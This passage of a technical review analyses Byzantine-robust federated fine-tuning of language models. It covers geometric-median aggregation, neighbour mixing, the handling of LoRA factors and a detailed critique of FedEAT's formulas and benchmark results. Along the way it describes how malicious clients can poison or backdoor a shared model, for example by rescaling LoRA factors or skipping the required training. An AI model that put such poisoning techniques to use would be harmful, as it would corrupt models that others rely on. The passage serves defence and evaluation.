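The coefficient $\kappa$ carries over to the finished model. In the version of training that Allouah and colleagues analyse, each honest client sends the gradient of its loss over all its data, and the server merges the gradients with $F$ and takes a step. After $T$ steps, the returned model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

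$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\hat\theta)\|^2\;\le\;4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}$ is the honest clients' average loss, $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest value the loss can approach, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss's gradient changes. $G^2$ is the largest possible variance among the honest clients' gradients at any model, so it measures how much their data differ. The left-hand side is zero when the honest clients' gradients cancel out, as they do at a model that minimizes the loss.

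More steps shrink the last term but do not change the error floor, $4\kappa G^2$. For ten clients, this floor is about $28G^2$ with two malicious clients and $144G^2$ with four. These are worst-case limits, and the real error may be far smaller. If the honest clients all have the same gradients, $G$ is zero and the floor disappears, even if there are attackers.

A better merging rule can lower the error floor but cannot remove it. Suppose the server is told that two of its ten clients are malicious, but not which two, and it receives eight 0s and two 1s. If the 1s are malicious, the honest average is 0. If two of the 0s are malicious, the honest clients sent six 0s and two 1s, and their average is 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is wrong in at least one of them. Even perfect optimisation does not help, because the server still cannot tell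 which clients are honest.

Allouah and colleagues use this example to show that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. This lower bound is 0.33 with two malicious clients out of ten and 2 with four, so the geometric median's proven coefficients are about 20 times higher. They also cite an earlier result that training as a whole has an unavoidable squared error proportional to $(f/n)\,G^2$.

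Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Federated Learning Robust to Byzantine Attacks* that training with the geometric median can reach the exact optimum. Their proof assumes that each client's gradient equals the whole federation's gradient on average, and that the differences between clients vanish as the model approaches the optimum. Clients whose data differ persistently do not meet these conditions, so the result does not contradict the point above.

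### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues propose an extra step before the merging rule. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, counting the update itself as one of them:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f}x_{i:j}$$

where $x_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th closest update to $x_i$. It then applies the geometric median, or another robust rule, to the mixed updates $y_1,\dots,y_n$.

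In another example with ten clients, six honest ones send 0, two honest ones send 1, and two malicious ones send 10. The honest average is 0.25, but the geometric median is 0, so the two unusual honest clients have no effect. With mixing, each honest client's eight nearest neighbours are the eight honest clients, so their updates all become 0.25. The malicious updates become 2.75. The geometric median of the mixed updates is 0.25, the same as the honest average.

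If the malicious clients instead send −0.9, their updates are closer to the six 0s than the honest 1s are. The 0s therefore mix with them and become −0.225, which is also the result. Without mixing, the result would have been 0, which is nearer to the honest average. Mixing therefore helps when malicious updates stand out, but can do harm when they are closer to the honest majority than the honest minority is.

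The theoretical guarantee has a similar limit. If a rule has coefficient $\kappa$, then mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa'\le\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

For 100 clients with two malicious, this lowers the geometric median's coefficient from about 4.2 to 0.84. For ten clients, it raises the coefficient from 7.1 to 16 with two malicious and from 36 to 197 with four, so it guarantees no improvement. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that the malicious share must be below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$ for a gain. This limit is about 10% when $\kappa=7.1$ and never exceeds 11%.

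Mixing did better in experiments than this guarantee suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and divided the digits very unevenly among the clients. They also tested bucketing, an older remedy that averages updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule. The table shows the geometric median's accuracy in percent under five attacks. Ordinary averaging with no malicious clients reached 98.0%.

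| Attack | Geometric median alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 92.0 | 39.8 | 81.3 |
| Fall of Empires | 65.6 | 44.7 | 75.3 |
| Label flipping | 93.9 | 96.2 | 94.2 |
| Sign flipping | 57.9 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| Mimic | 96.9 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| Worst of the five | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Mixing raised the worst result by 17 points but lowered the result under the A Little Is Enough attack by 11 points. Bucketing did well against three attacks and badly against the other two. A single bad update spoils its whole bucket, and Wang and colleagues note that buckets of two can cut the tolerable share of malicious clients from one half to one quarter.

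These accuracies are the highest each model reached during training, so the finished models may have been less accurate. Results also varied considerably between the five runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points for the geometric median alone under sign flipping.

Mixing compares every pair of updates, which takes little computation for ten or twenty clients. It also requires the number of malicious clients and access to each client's update, so a federation that adopts it loses RFA's compatibility with secure aggregation.

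### Where mixing fails

Ergisi and colleagues tested mixing with the geometric median on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a harder task than digits, with three malicious clients out of ten. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, the model reached 80.8% accuracy when the clients had similar data and 12.1% when their data were very different, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. These figures come from the training method that did best with similar data. The three other methods they tried on very different data scored between 10% and 21%. In a separate test with 20 clients and very different data, accuracy fell from 52.6% with two malicious clients to 31.9% with four and 19.3% with six.

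Under sign flipping, plain averaging scored 64.0% and mixing with the geometric median scored 51.3%. Ergisi and colleagues suggest that averaging stays closest to the honest majority in this case, while the robust rules sometimes mistake malicious updates for honest ones. Under an attack with very large updates, averaging fell to 10%, while mixing with the geometric median scored 68.2%.

Wang and colleagues tested how much clients' data can differ before mixing stops helping. They trained on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious, and varied the share of the data that they sorted by digit before dividing it among the clients. Mixing improved RFA's accuracy when they sorted up to 60% of the data. When they sorted more than 80%, RFA with mixing failed because the neighbours of an honest update increasingly included malicious ones.

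Their own rule averages only the updates within a certain distance of the current estimate, which removes the constant pull that distant clients have on a geometric median. With half the data sorted and five malicious clients, RFA stayed above 92% under five attacks but fell to 21.6% under a sixth, whereas the new rule never fell below 95.0%. Setting the cut-off requires an estimate of how many clients are malicious. In principle, the cut-off can also exclude an honest client with unusual data entirely, whereas a geometric median would still give that client some influence.

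### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

Suppose ten honest hospitals train a model with a single parameter. Six treat mostly adults and return 0, and four treat mostly children and return 1. The mean is 0.4, which reflects both groups. The geometric median is 0, because more than half of the values are 0. If each hospital's loss is half the squared distance from its own best value, the average loss is 0.12 at the mean and 0.20 at the geometric median. The geometric median fits the adult hospitals perfectly but gives the children's hospitals a model no better than if they had not taken part.

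Further rounds do not correct this, because the same six hospitals are the majority each time. If two of them joined the other four, the geometric median would jump from 0 to 1, while the mean would move only from 0.4 to 0.6. Real updates have many dimensions and vary within each group, so the smaller group usually keeps some influence.

According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), the geometric median of several groups can also be a compromise that matches no client's direction, which slows training. The mean can have the same problem, so neglecting smaller groups is the more distinctive weakness of the geometric median.

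Measured accuracy losses range from negligible to severe. Pillutla and colleagues measured a loss of 1.4 points when clients' data differed only in handwriting. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, used 20 clients and split the data so unevenly that each client had no examples of some classes. The table shows accuracy in percent without any attack.

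| Task | Local steps per round | Similar data: mean / geometric median | Very unlike data: mean / geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 97.1 / 96.0 | 96.7 / 57.6 |
| MNIST | 50 | 98.1 / 95.2 | 96.9 / 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 82.4 / 63.3 | 81.2 / 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 80.2 / 72.9 | 63.4 / 28.0 |

When clients' data differed greatly, the geometric median lost between 35 and 64 points. Li and colleagues' MNIST result with no attacker was about the same as the geometric median's worst result under attack in Allouah and colleagues' MNIST test, 57.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that rules based on distance tend to select a single client's update, which represents the others poorly. Krum does exactly that, but a geometric median usually lies between the updates. The 19-point loss on CIFAR-10 with similar data is also surprisingly large, so part of the loss may come from how Li and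 colleagues computed the median.

A more recent paper, *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (Makris, Dousis and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller and less consistent loss of accuracy, though it tested the coordinate-wise median, not the geometric median. The experiments used ten honest clients with moderately different data and ran for 25 rounds. On CIFAR-10 the median reached 27.1% accuracy, against 32.6% for FedProx, a method that averages updates but discourages clients from moving far from the shared model. The gap was already 4.0 points when clients had similar data, so the differences between clients account for little of the 5.5-point gap. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the median was the most accurate of the seven methods tested, with 79.2% against 65.7% for FedProx.

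These experiments all used image classifiers much smaller than a language model, so how much the geometric median would reduce performance in federated fine-tuning remains uncertain. A consortium can measure this by training once with the mean and once with the geometric median, without simulating any attack. It should compare the two models on each member's own data, since an average over all members can hide a large loss for the smallest group.

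## FedEAT: how the two defences are combined

FedEAT uses adversarial training on the clients and geometric median aggregation on the server. Pang and colleagues, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, proposed it in February 2025 in response to three problems of federated language models: clients whose data differ, malicious clients, and altered inputs. They use adversarial training against altered inputs and the geometric median against the other two problems.

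The paper still appears to be a preprint. Its public record lists one version, dated 17 February 2025, and no journal reference. A footer in the paper names the proceedings of the 41st International Conference on Machine Learning, but that conference took place in 2024, before the paper existed. The 2025 conference was the 42nd, and its papers are in PMLR's *Volume 267* (2025). The footer is probably left over from a template and is not evidence that the conference accepted the paper.

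### Why the clients perturb embeddings

Pang and colleagues chose to perturb embeddings partly to avoid the computation needed to search for adversarial text. That computation is a bigger burden in federated training, because the clients have to run the attacks on their own hardware, which may be modest.

Attacking embeddings requires a model that accepts vectors in place of tokens, both in training and in use, which Pang and colleagues name as a limitation. They worked with versions of Gemma, Phi-3-mini, Mistral and Zephyr, four small models also used in the CAT experiments.

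### One round of FedEAT

At the start of a round, the server picks $m$ of the $n$ clients at random and sends them the current global model. Each client then does the following:

1. It copies the global model's parameters into its own model, $\theta_c$.
2. It takes an instruction $x$ with its reference answer $y$ and looks up the embeddings $z$ of the instruction.
3. It computes how the loss changes with $z$, multiplies this gradient by a step size $\alpha$, and projects the result onto the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$. This gives the perturbation $e$.
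4. It adds the perturbation to the embeddings: $z_{\text{adv}}=z+e$.
5. It computes the loss on $z_{\text{adv}}$, still with $y$ as the right answer.
6. It takes one gradient step on $\theta_c$ to reduce that loss, and moves on to the next example.

After $E$ passes over its data, the client returns $\theta_c$. The server repeats Weiszfeld's update on the returned models until the estimate of their geometric median converges. That estimate becomes the next global model, and the procedure runs for $T$ rounds.

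Each Weiszfeld estimate is a weighted average of the client models. FedEAT therefore differs from adversarial training with FedAvg only in how much weight the server gives each client's model.

Unlike RFA, FedEAT does not weight clients by how much data they have, so a clinic with 200 records has the same weight as a hospital with 200,000. This prevents one large client from dominating the model, but it also lets an attacker gain influence by enrolling many small clients. The server runs all the Weiszfeld passes itself, which requires access to every client's model, so the algorithm as written does not work with secure aggregation.

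### Ordinary instructions instead of dangerous requests

Pang and colleagues cite CAT as their inspiration. CAT attacks harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them, whereas FedEAT attacks everyday instructions and trains the model to keep giving the same answers. These instructions come from alpaca-gpt4, a public dataset with answers written by GPT-4.

| | FreeLB | CAT | FedEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
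| Examples under attack | ordinary language tasks | harmful requests | ordinary instructions |
| Aim of the attack | make the right answer less likely | make a harmful answer more likely | make the reference answer less likely |
| What the model learns | to give the right answer anyway | to refuse | to give the reference answer anyway |

Suppose an instruction asks for the three primary colours. FedEAT shifts the instruction's embeddings to make the model less likely to list the colours, and then trains the model to list them from the shifted embeddings. This loss does not train the model to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions.

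The table shows that FedEAT is much closer to FreeLB, which Zhu and colleagues developed to make BERT-like models generalise better. FedEAT differs mainly in using models that generate text and training them on several clients.

Xhonneux and colleagues drew this distinction when they compared CAT with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's hidden layers without aiming at any particular output. In some cases, latent adversarial training made models more likely to forget triggers that poisoned data had planted. Training with an untargeted attack can therefore have safety benefits, and FedEAT's might too. But CAT's success against jailbreaks is not evidence for FedEAT, because FedEAT lacks CAT's training data and target answers.

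### An objective with the wrong sign

The paper states the clients' goal as

$$\min_\theta\Big(L(f(z),y)-\lambda\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(f(z+\delta),y)\Big)$$

The first term is the loss on the unaltered instruction. The second is the loss under the worst permitted perturbation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because the second term is subtracted, a model can lower the total by doing worse under attack.

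If $\lambda=0.5$, a model with a loss of 0.5 on unaltered instructions and 0.8 under attack scores $0.5-0.4=0.1$. A model with the same loss on unaltered instructions but a loss of 6 under attack scores $0.5-3=-2.5$, so minimizing the objective favours the more fragile model. The objective also has no lower bound, since the loss under attack can grow without limit.

Pang and colleagues say that the second term maximises the loss from the perturbation and so forces the model to become robust. This conflates the aim of the attack with the aim of training. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to raise the loss, and training should then choose $\theta$ to lower it. With a plus sign, the objective does what they describe, and the two models score 0.9 and 3.5.

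The client algorithm follows neither version. It trains only on the perturbed embeddings, with no separate term for unaltered instructions and no $\lambda$. This is the standard formulation by Mądry and colleagues, applied to embeddings, and it is a reasonable choice. Training without the clean term still limits the clean loss, because a perturbation of zero is always permitted and the worst-case loss therefore can't be lower than the clean loss. Without $\lambda$, however, the client has to use the perturbation radius to trade clean accuracy against robustness.

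The experiments very probably used the algorithm rather than the stated objective, because the trained models still answered ordinary questions well. A model trained to increase its own loss under small perturbations would be unlikely to answer them well.

### Perturbations that can outgrow their limit

For the attack itself, the paper gives the update

$$z^{t+1}=z^t+\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\alpha\nabla L(f(z^t),y)\big)$$

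The projection applies to each step and not to the sum of the steps. In one dimension, let the radius be 0.1 and let every gradient step have a length of 0.3 in the same direction. The projection cuts each step to 0.1, but after ten steps the embedding has moved by 1.0, ten times the permitted distance. Ordinary PGD keeps track of the total perturbation and projects that:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta^t+\alpha\nabla L(f(z+\delta^t),y)\big)$$

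With the same numbers, the embedding moves by 0.1 in the first step and stays there.

The two formulas agree for a single step from the original embedding. As written, the client algorithm takes only one step, but the text describes several and a diagram adds a random starting perturbation. The attack could therefore be implemented either with one step, as listed, or with several steps and the corrected projection. One step roughly doubles a client's computation compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and ten steps multiply it by eleven.

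FedEAT's formula also uses the raw gradient, whereas CAT uses only the sign of each coordinate. On an example the model already answers confidently, the loss and its gradient are often close to zero, so a raw step may hardly move the embeddings. The attack can then weaken as training succeeds, unless $\alpha$ is large enough that the projection determines the size of the perturbation.

The radius is also ambiguous. CAT limits the shift of each token separately, while FedEAT gives a single limit, $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$. If this limit covers the whole prompt and the distance is Euclidean, an attack spread evenly over 100 tokens can move each of them by only $\epsilon/\sqrt{100}$, a tenth of the radius. The same $\epsilon$ then gives a much weaker attack than in CAT, and the attack on each token weakens as prompts get longer.

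### What an idle client does to the server's formula

FedEAT's server uses Weiszfeld's update without setting a minimum for the distances it divides by. The paper uses $t$ for both training rounds and passes of this update, so the first pass presumably starts from the previous global model. In that case, a client that returns the model unchanged causes a division by zero. A non-malicious client could do this, for example if its training program crashed.

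Pillutla and colleagues' smoothed version, with its minimum distance $\nu$, prevents this. According to *FedSecurity* (2023), a library of attacks and defences for federated learning, people use the smoothed algorithm for RFA in practice.

Even with smoothing, the estimate can be slow to move away from a starting point that matches one client's value. Suppose nine of ten clients return a parameter value of 1, the idle client returns the old value of 0, and $\nu=10^{-6}$. The geometric median is 1. Starting from 0, the first pass gives the idle client a weight of a million and each of the others a weight of one, so the estimate moves to 0.000009. After three passes, the number used in the RFA experiments, it is 0.0007. It reaches 0.35 after six passes and 0.98 after eight.

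A server that stops when the estimate barely changes could stop after the first pass and discard the whole round. Starting from the previous global model protects well against very distant updates, but the server should also require a minimum number of passes or move the starting point slightly away from any client model that coincides with it.

### Distances between LoRA factors

Pang and colleagues describe aggregating "model parameters" in both their algorithms and their experiments, but don't specify whether these are full models or LoRA factors. *FedReFT*, which adopted the geometric median partly because of FedEAT, cites it as showing that LoRA-based federated systems can use this rule. If FedEAT does use LoRA, its formulas leave open a choice that can change the result considerably.

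A LoRA correction is a product $BA$, and many pairs of factors give the same product. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ changes nothing in the model. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$BA=(BQ)(Q^{-1}A)$$

*Beyond Factor Aggregation* (Chen, Liu and Zhu, 2026) argues that a server should not treat the factors as meaningful quantities. If two clients express the same correction with different factors, a rule that works on factors may treat them differently.

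The problem is more serious for a geometric median than for an average, because the median depends on distances. For example, if the matrices are single numbers, two honest clients might propose corrections of 1 and 0.9 while a malicious one proposes −1. The table shows two ways of writing these three corrections as pairs $(B,A)$. The last two columns give the resulting correction when the server combines the pairs and then multiplies.

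| Honest client 1 | Honest client 2 | Malicious client | Average of factors | Geometric median of factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 10) | (0.1, 9) | (−0.1, 10) | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0.9) | (−1, 1) | 0.32 | 0.93 |

In the first row, the malicious client's factors are 0.2 away from honest client 1's, while honest client 2's are 1 away. The geometric median therefore treats honest client 2 as the outlier and does worse than plain averaging. In the second row, it works as intended. The geometric median of the products themselves is 0.9 in both rows.

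Unequal scales like those in the first row can occur in practice. LoRA training usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values, so the entries of $B$ tend to be small at first.

Clients can also scale their factors differently. Four clients with the pairs $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(2,0.5)$ and $(-2,-0.5)$ all propose a correction of 1, but the geometric median of their factors is $(0,0)$, which means no correction. Honest clients are unlikely to drift this far apart within a round, because they all start from the same factors. But a malicious client can choose any scaling, and Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that factors that look normal individually can form a harmful product.

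### The error from combining factors separately

The bias from averaging $B$ and $A$ separately remains even with honest clients and well-scaled factors. Let every client start from $B_0$ and $A_0$ and return $B_0+\eta b_i$ and $A_0+\eta a_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For $m$ equally weighted clients the difference is

$$\frac1m\sum_i B_iA_i-\bar B\bar A=\eta^2\Big(\frac1m\sum_i b_ia_i-\bar b\,\bar a\Big)$$

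*SeFoRA* (2026) gives the size of this error as proportional to $\eta^2$ for one local step and $\eta^2E^2$ for $E$ steps, so doubling the local training roughly quadruples it. Each FedEAT client runs through its whole dataset at least once per round, which can take thousands of steps.

*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) expands the product of the averages to show where the error comes from:

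$$\bar B\bar A=\sum_i p_i^2B_iA_i+\sum_{i\ne j}p_ip_jB_iA_j$$

With ten equally weighted clients, the terms that pair a client's $B$ with its own $A$ carry only 10% of the total weight. The other 90% pairs one client's $B$ with another's $A$, a combination that no client trained. A malicious client's $B$ therefore multiplies the honest clients' $A$ matrices as well as its own.

The simplest remedy is to freeze $A$ at the same values for every client and train only $B$, as FFA-LoRA does. Multiplying the merged $B$ by the shared $A$ then gives exactly the merged product, and no client can rescale the factors. In *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) train the two factors in turn, which keeps both adjustable.

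Freezing $A$ lowers accuracy somewhat. Chen, Liu and Zhu tested it on five language-understanding evaluations with three clients whose data differed greatly, and it averaged 79.1%, compared with 81.0% for separately averaged factors. With more similar data, the figures were 86.7% and 88.4%.

### Taking the median of the products

The cleanest option is the geometric median of the products $P_i=B_iA_i$. At first sight this requires the server to build full-sized matrices. But Weiszfeld's algorithm needs only distances, and for rank-8 corrections the server can compute them from the inner products

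$$\langle P_i,P_j\rangle=\mathrm{tr}\big[(B_i^\top B_j)(A_jA_i^\top)\big]$$

Both matrices in round brackets are 8 by 8. Every estimate is a weighted average $\sum_jc_jP_j$, so its distance to each client's product can also be computed from these inner products. The server can find the final weights without building any full-sized product.

The merged correction then has a rank of up to $8m$, or 80 for ten clients. The server can send it at that rank, which increases communication, or compress it back to rank 8 and lose some of the correction. It could also have the clients add the correction to their frozen weights and start the next round with new factors.

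Chen, Liu and Zhu propose another way to do this, called GLoRA. The server finds a set of perpendicular directions that the clients' $B$ matrices share and rewrites each product in coordinates along them. Rescaling a client's factors doesn't change these coordinates. If the server keeps enough directions, averaging the coordinates gives the exact average of the products.

GLoRA reached 81.9% in the test where the data differed greatly and 89.4% in the other, slightly above separate averaging in both. Its merging took 2.2 to 8.3 seconds depending on settings, compared with 1.3 seconds for averaging the factors and 70.7 seconds for a method that builds the full products.

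GLoRA ends by averaging, so it does not protect against a malicious client. A server could replace that average with a geometric median, since distances between the coordinates equal distances between the corresponding parts of the products. A malicious client would still have some influence over which directions the server keeps, but sending a larger update would not increase it.

Recent defences for federated LoRA mostly try to recognise bad updates. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a classifier in advance on labelled benign and malicious changes to the $B$ matrices, then uses it to score clients during training. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) treats each client's LoRA update as a node in a network whose links can join more than two clients, and trains a neural network to find the updates that do not fit. On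 two text-classification datasets, this method improved accuracy by 1.21% over existing defences and lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 13.34%. Both methods need a trained detector, so they are more complicated than a geometric median and depend on what the detector has learned to recognise.

### A threat model without clients

Pang and colleagues assume an attacker who can change only the model's input. The attacker adds a perturbation of at most $\epsilon$, found with PGD or the one-step gradient method FGSM, and tries to cause wrong predictions on altered inputs while keeping accuracy on clean data high. The second aim is odd, because changing some inputs has no effect on how the model handles unaltered ones. It would make more sense for a malicious client planting a backdoor, who wants the model to pass ordinary tests.

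The definition also uses $x+\delta$ for the altered input, as is done for images. For text, this makes sense only if $x$ stands for embeddings. A client can alter embeddings in its own copy of the model, but an ordinary user cannot.

The definition omits malicious clients, although they are the reason for using the geometric median. It does not limit the share of clients in a round that can be malicious, even though the median's guarantee fails once that share reaches one half. It also does not specify whether malicious clients know the merging rule or the other clients' updates, or whether they cooperate. Li and colleagues describe malicious clients in enough detail to test a defence against them. These clients can upload any finite parameters and see every global model, but not honest clients' data, and they keep the change in their LoRA products small to avoid detection.

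FedEAT does not check that clients have done the adversarial training before it aggregates their models. A client could skip the perturbations and train on the plain instructions, which would save it about 91% of the computation if the others run ten-step attacks. Its update would probably look unremarkable, because it comes from the same kind of data and the same starting model. If more than half of the clients in a round did this and returned similar models, the geometric median would tend to be close to those models and give less weight to the adversarially trained ones.

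## FedEAT: measured robustness and measured cost

Pang and colleagues conclude that FedEAT makes federated language models more robust with minimal loss of performance. They trained Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B with FedEAT and with ordinary FedAvg, and compared how the models answered short classification questions before and after small changes to the wording. By their measure, robustness improved on three models and got worse on Mistral.

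### The test questions

The 456 questions come from four tasks in *TrustLLM* (2024), a set of tests for language models that draws on more than 30 datasets. Each question has an original and an altered version.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 131 |
| QQP | whether two questions ask the same thing | 71 |
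| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 121 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 133 |

One QNLI item pairs the question "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?" with a sentence that mentions a huge influx and the republic's entire population but breaks off just before the figure. The sentence doesn't answer the question, so the correct label is "no." The altered version adds a meaningless web link after the question, which made older language models switch their answer to "yes."

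This item comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the collection from which *TrustLLM* took its questions. *Adversarial GLUE* applied 14 attack methods to standard language-understanding tasks. Some methods replace words with synonyms or misspell them ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish"). Others rephrase the whole sentence or add a distraction, and people wrote some items by hand.

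Wang and colleagues filtered out about 90% of the automatically generated items because the change altered the meaning or confused human readers too. They also discarded word-level changes that affected more than 15% of the words, and kept an automatic attack only if it fooled all three target models, which were versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

The questions are therefore real text with reliable answers, which makes them a fairer test of FedEAT than more shifted embeddings would be. But the attacks target models from 2018 and 2019, and nobody adapted them to Zephyr or Mistral, so a good score shows only that a model can withstand a fixed set of older attacks. *TrustLLM* uses them to test robustness to "natural noise", such as typing errors, and covers malicious attacks separately.

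### What FedAvg and FedEAT scored

The table gives averages over the four tasks, in percent. Attack success counts only questions that the model first got right.

| Model | Attack success, FedAvg | Attack success, FedEAT | Clean accuracy, FedAvg | Clean accuracy, FedEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 10.9 | 10.6 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25.9 | 25.2 | 77.2 | 75.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.0 | 16.6 | 62.5 | 70.1 |
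| Zephyr 7B | 17.6 | 14.4 | 72.9 | 70.6 |

Zephyr comes closest to the pattern that Pang and colleagues describe, with attack success falling by 3.2 points and clean accuracy by 2.3. On Phi-3-mini, FedEAT lowered attack success by 0.7 points and accuracy by 1.7. Mistral became much more accurate on ordinary questions and slightly more vulnerable to attack, the opposite of what one would expect from adversarial training.

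### Accuracy under attack

Neither measure shows how often a model is right when the wording has been tampered with, which is what a user would notice. If $A$ is clean accuracy, $S$ is the attack success rate and $g$ is the share of wrong answers that the alteration happens to turn right, then

$$A_{\text{attack}}=A(1-S)+(1-A)\,g$$

The formula applies only when every altered question has an original with the same correct answer, as in *TrustLLM*. If few wrong answers become correct, the last term is small and accuracy under attack is roughly $A(1-S)$.

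*TrustLLM* also measured accuracy on the altered questions directly, so its results for an off-the-shelf Mistral 7B can be used to test this shortcut. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Task | Right before alteration | Of these, wrong afterwards | Estimated accuracy under attack | Measured accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 43 of 71 | 3 | 56.3% | 57.7% |
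| SST-2 | 100 of 131 | 33 | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| MNLI | 57 of 121 | 6 | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| QNLI | 84 of 133 | 16 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

The estimate is off by a single QQP question, which the model got wrong at first and right after the alteration. For weaker models, the estimate is far off. Koala 13B, an older chatbot, averaged 53.1% accuracy on the original questions with an attack success rate of 41.7%, so the estimate would be about 31%. Its measured accuracy on the altered questions was 53.3%, because it gained about as many right answers as it lost, much as someone guessing would.

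Applied to the averages for FedAvg and FedEAT, the shortcut gives:

| Model | FedAvg | FedEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.513 × 0.891 = 0.457 | 0.532 × 0.894 = 0.476 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.772 × 0.741 = 0.572 | 0.755 × 0.748 = 0.565 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.625 × 0.850 = 0.531 | 0.701 × 0.834 = 0.585 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.729 × 0.824 = 0.601 | 0.706 × 0.856 = 0.604 |

Multiplying averages introduces a further error when a model is both most accurate and most easily fooled on the same task, as the off-the-shelf Mistral was on SST-2. Multiplying within each task and then averaging avoids this error. It lowers Mistral's figures to about 0.51 for FedAvg and 0.56 for FedEAT. Phi-3-mini still falls from about 0.57 with FedAvg to 0.56 with FedEAT, and Zephyr stays near 0.60 with both.

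So FedEAT's clearest success leaves Zephyr about as accurate on the altered questions as FedAvg does. Trained with FedAvg, Zephyr answers 72.9% of the original questions correctly, and the alterations lower that by 12.8 points to 60.1%. Trained with FedEAT, it loses only 10.2 points, but it starts at 70.6% and so ends at 60.4%.

Mistral gives about five more right answers in every 100 under attack after FedEAT than after FedAvg. The whole gain comes from questions that it now answers correctly in their original form. It does not resist the alterations better, since by the cruder calculation from averages it loses 11.6 answers to them after FedEAT and 9.4 after FedAvg.

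The attack success rate still matters to someone who mainly wants consistent answers, such as a bank that doesn't want a typing error to reverse a decision. Zephyr improved by that standard. The "robustness score" in *TrustLLM* subtracts the attack success rate from accuracy under attack, and Zephyr's would rise from about 0.42 to 0.46. But each answer lost to an attack lowers this score twice, by reducing accuracy and by raising the attack success rate, so the score favours a model that loses few answers over one that gets more right.

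FedEAT leaves Zephyr's accuracy under attack unchanged, lowers Phi-3-mini's very slightly, and raises Mistral's for some reason other than robustness. "Minimal performance loss" fairly describes the clean accuracies, at least on these four tasks, but there is much less evidence of the robustness that was supposed to justify the loss.

### A zero that means "yes"

Gemma's attack success rate is zero on some tasks because the model answers "yes" to every question, not because it is robust.

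*TrustLLM* shows the same pattern. Llama 2 7B had the lowest average attack success rate of the 16 models tested, 6.8%, and a rate of zero on both QQP and MNLI. Its accuracy was 46.4% on QQP and 25.2% on MNLI, both before and after the alterations. The MNLI score is below the roughly one third expected from guessing randomly among the task's three possible answers.

Models giving the same answer to every question could also explain some of the identical scores in the FedEAT results, which appear across training methods and even across models. Two models that always answer "yes" get the same questions right, whatever their training. Small tests also make coincidences more likely, since a model can get only 72 different scores on 71 questions. A copying error would look the same in a table of percentages, so only the individual answers could show which explanation is right.

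Gemma's average is therefore weak evidence. Its clean accuracy under FedAvg is 51.3%, close to what a model could get by guessing, and the small improvement after FedEAT could come from a slight change in how often Gemma answers "yes".

### Answers that never enter the score

*TrustLLM*'s marking can also distort a comparison. The benchmark looks for expected words such as "yes" or "no" and ignores any reply that lacks them. Suppose a model gets 70 questions right and 20 wrong, and gives rambling replies with no clear answer to the other 10. Its reported accuracy is 70/90, or 77.8%.

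This can leave very little to measure. The QNLI scores of Baichuan 13B, a Chinese model in the same benchmark, are consistent with as few as 12 marked questions out of 133, with seven right before the alteration and nine after it. Its SST-2 scores are consistent with 15 out of 131. The off-the-shelf Mistral's scores, by contrast, are consistent with the full number of questions in every task.

The rule matters for FedEAT because Pang and colleagues trained the models on general instructions, not on these four tasks, and such training can change how a model phrases its replies. If FedEAT made Mistral's answers easier to mark, or changed which questions it answered clearly, Mistral's clean accuracy could move without any change in understanding. A count of unmarked replies for each model would show whether this happened.

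Such an effect is worth considering because 7.6 points is a large gain. FreeLB, the older method that FedEAT most resembles, raised overall scores on ordinary language tasks by about a point at most, even though it trained the models on those tasks. It also seems unlikely that ordinary training had damaged the model in a way that FedEAT avoided. The FedAvg version of Mistral scored 62.5%, close to the off-the-shelf model's 61.8% in *TrustLLM*, though the two tests may not have used the same version.

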